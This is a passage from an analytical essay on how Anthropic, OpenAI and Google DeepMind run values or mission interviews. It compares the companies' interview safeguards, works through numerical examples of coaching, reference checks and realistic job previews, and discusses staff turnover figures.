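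The ratios also vary by source. OODA Loop quotes SignalFire's 2025 figures for engineers of 2.68 hires per departure at Anthropic and 2.18 at OpenAI. Zeki's figure for Anthropic in the same year is about eight times as high. SignalFire and Zeki counted different kinds of staff, but a gap that wide is a good reason not to rely heavily on either figure.

Money and working conditions could explain low turnover even if the interview had no effect. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash-heavy offers, falling morale and the appeal of shares in companies that hadn't yet gone public. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research, which mattered to people who had joined a research lab and were now building products for Google. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) also cites computing power and influence over what gets built as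 reasons to move. An engineer who moved to Anthropic for any of these reasons would improve its figures as much as one who moved for the mission.

Anthropic's stock market listing could provide a better test of conviction than an interview. Employees who were waiting to sell their shares will have less reason to stay once they have sold them, so staying will be some evidence of conviction, though they may simply like the work.

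### What would improve these interviews

Research on hiring supports asking every candidate the same questions, scoring the answers against a written guide, having more than one person rate each candidate, and preferring evidence of past conduct to opinions. Millet, whose company sells hiring tests, recommends most of this and says that when interviewers each ask a values question in their own way and score it "on gut feel", the scores reflect the interviewer rather than the candidate. Each of the three companies is known to do some of these things.

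| Safeguard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Suggested, not fully scripted | Promises a consistent process; no published list | None published |
| Scoring guide | None published | Wants a consistent measure in its mission interview pilot | Promises "clearly defined criteria" but doesn't publish them |
| Training | Several stages, after at least 30 days in the job | Certification for mission interviewers | Unknown; human resources staff seem to conduct the interview |
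| Several raters | One culture interviewer, then a group decision | Four to six final interviewers | Several interviewers; candidates describe one for culture |
| Past conduct | The moral quandary, and reportedly references about conflict | Recruiters ask for examples of ownership and agency | Structured accounts of past achievements |

Lewis told SignalFire that interviewers at Anthropic receive training and have to demonstrate a deep understanding of the company's culture. Heather Doshay, a SignalFire partner, says the preparation includes "scorecard calibration". If she means that interviewers practise scoring the same answers and compare results, Anthropic's interview is more structured than candidates' accounts suggest. But the 30-day minimum means that a person could be judging others' fit with the culture after experiencing it for only a month.

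If a company asks every candidate the same questions, candidates and their coaches can prepare answers once those questions appear on Blind. This matters more in values interviews than in coding interviews. Millet's company recommends asking identical questions in an identical order, but it also complains that the stock question has leaked and now measures preparation. Anthropic could avoid this problem by rotating a large set of similar questions and scoring all the answers with one guide, so that interviewers could still compare candidates who had faced different dilemmas.

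Anthropic could easily add a second rater. It already uses Claude to transcribe interviews, so a colleague who never met the candidate could score the transcript without being swayed by charm. This wouldn't catch a well-prepared lie, because both raters would be judging the same story.

Checking a candidate's story with other people is more useful. In the worked example, suppose the company also asks former colleagues how each candidate behaved, and this check passes 80% of committed candidates and 50% of the others, regardless of how they did in the interview. Of the 760 coached candidates who passed the interview, 524 would remain, and 73% of them would be committed. That is slightly better than the interview alone achieved before anyone hired a coach. But the company would reject another 96 committed candidates, and referees chosen by the candidate would probably be less accurate than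 the former colleagues in this example.

Structure may also make interviews fairer. In the averages that Sackett and colleagues compiled, the gap between Black and White candidates' scores was smaller in structured interviews than in unstructured ones.

Anthropic could check whether its interview predicts anything by comparing employees' scores with what they later did. But it seldom hires people with low ratings, so it would mostly be comparing good scores with slightly better ones. It could widen the range by hiring a few technically excellent candidates despite mediocre ratings, without telling their managers the scores, but a company that believes in its interview is unlikely to do this.

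### Informing candidates and putting some off

The interview may not have to detect conviction if it leads some candidates to decide to work elsewhere, as the warning in Anthropic's stock question may. All three companies tell candidates that the interview is also their chance to learn about the employer, and OpenAI's recruiters want them to find out whether the company "is the right place" for them.

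Gardner (2012) cites evidence that realistic job previews, in which an employer describes both the attractive and unattractive parts of a job, encourage poorly suited applicants to withdraw. It was still unclear how previews shape applicants' sense of whether they fit.

Even modest deterrence could offset much of the effect of coaching. If a quarter of the 280 coached, uncommitted candidates in the example withdrew after hearing what the company expected of them, 210 would remain alongside the 480 committed ones. The committed share would be 70%, almost what it was before the coaching.

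But the people who withdraw may not be the ones the company most wants to lose. A candidate who takes the warning seriously enough to turn down a large salary is probably fairly honest. Someone who wants only the shares can hear the same warning, decide they are unlikely to become worthless before he sells them, and accept the offer.
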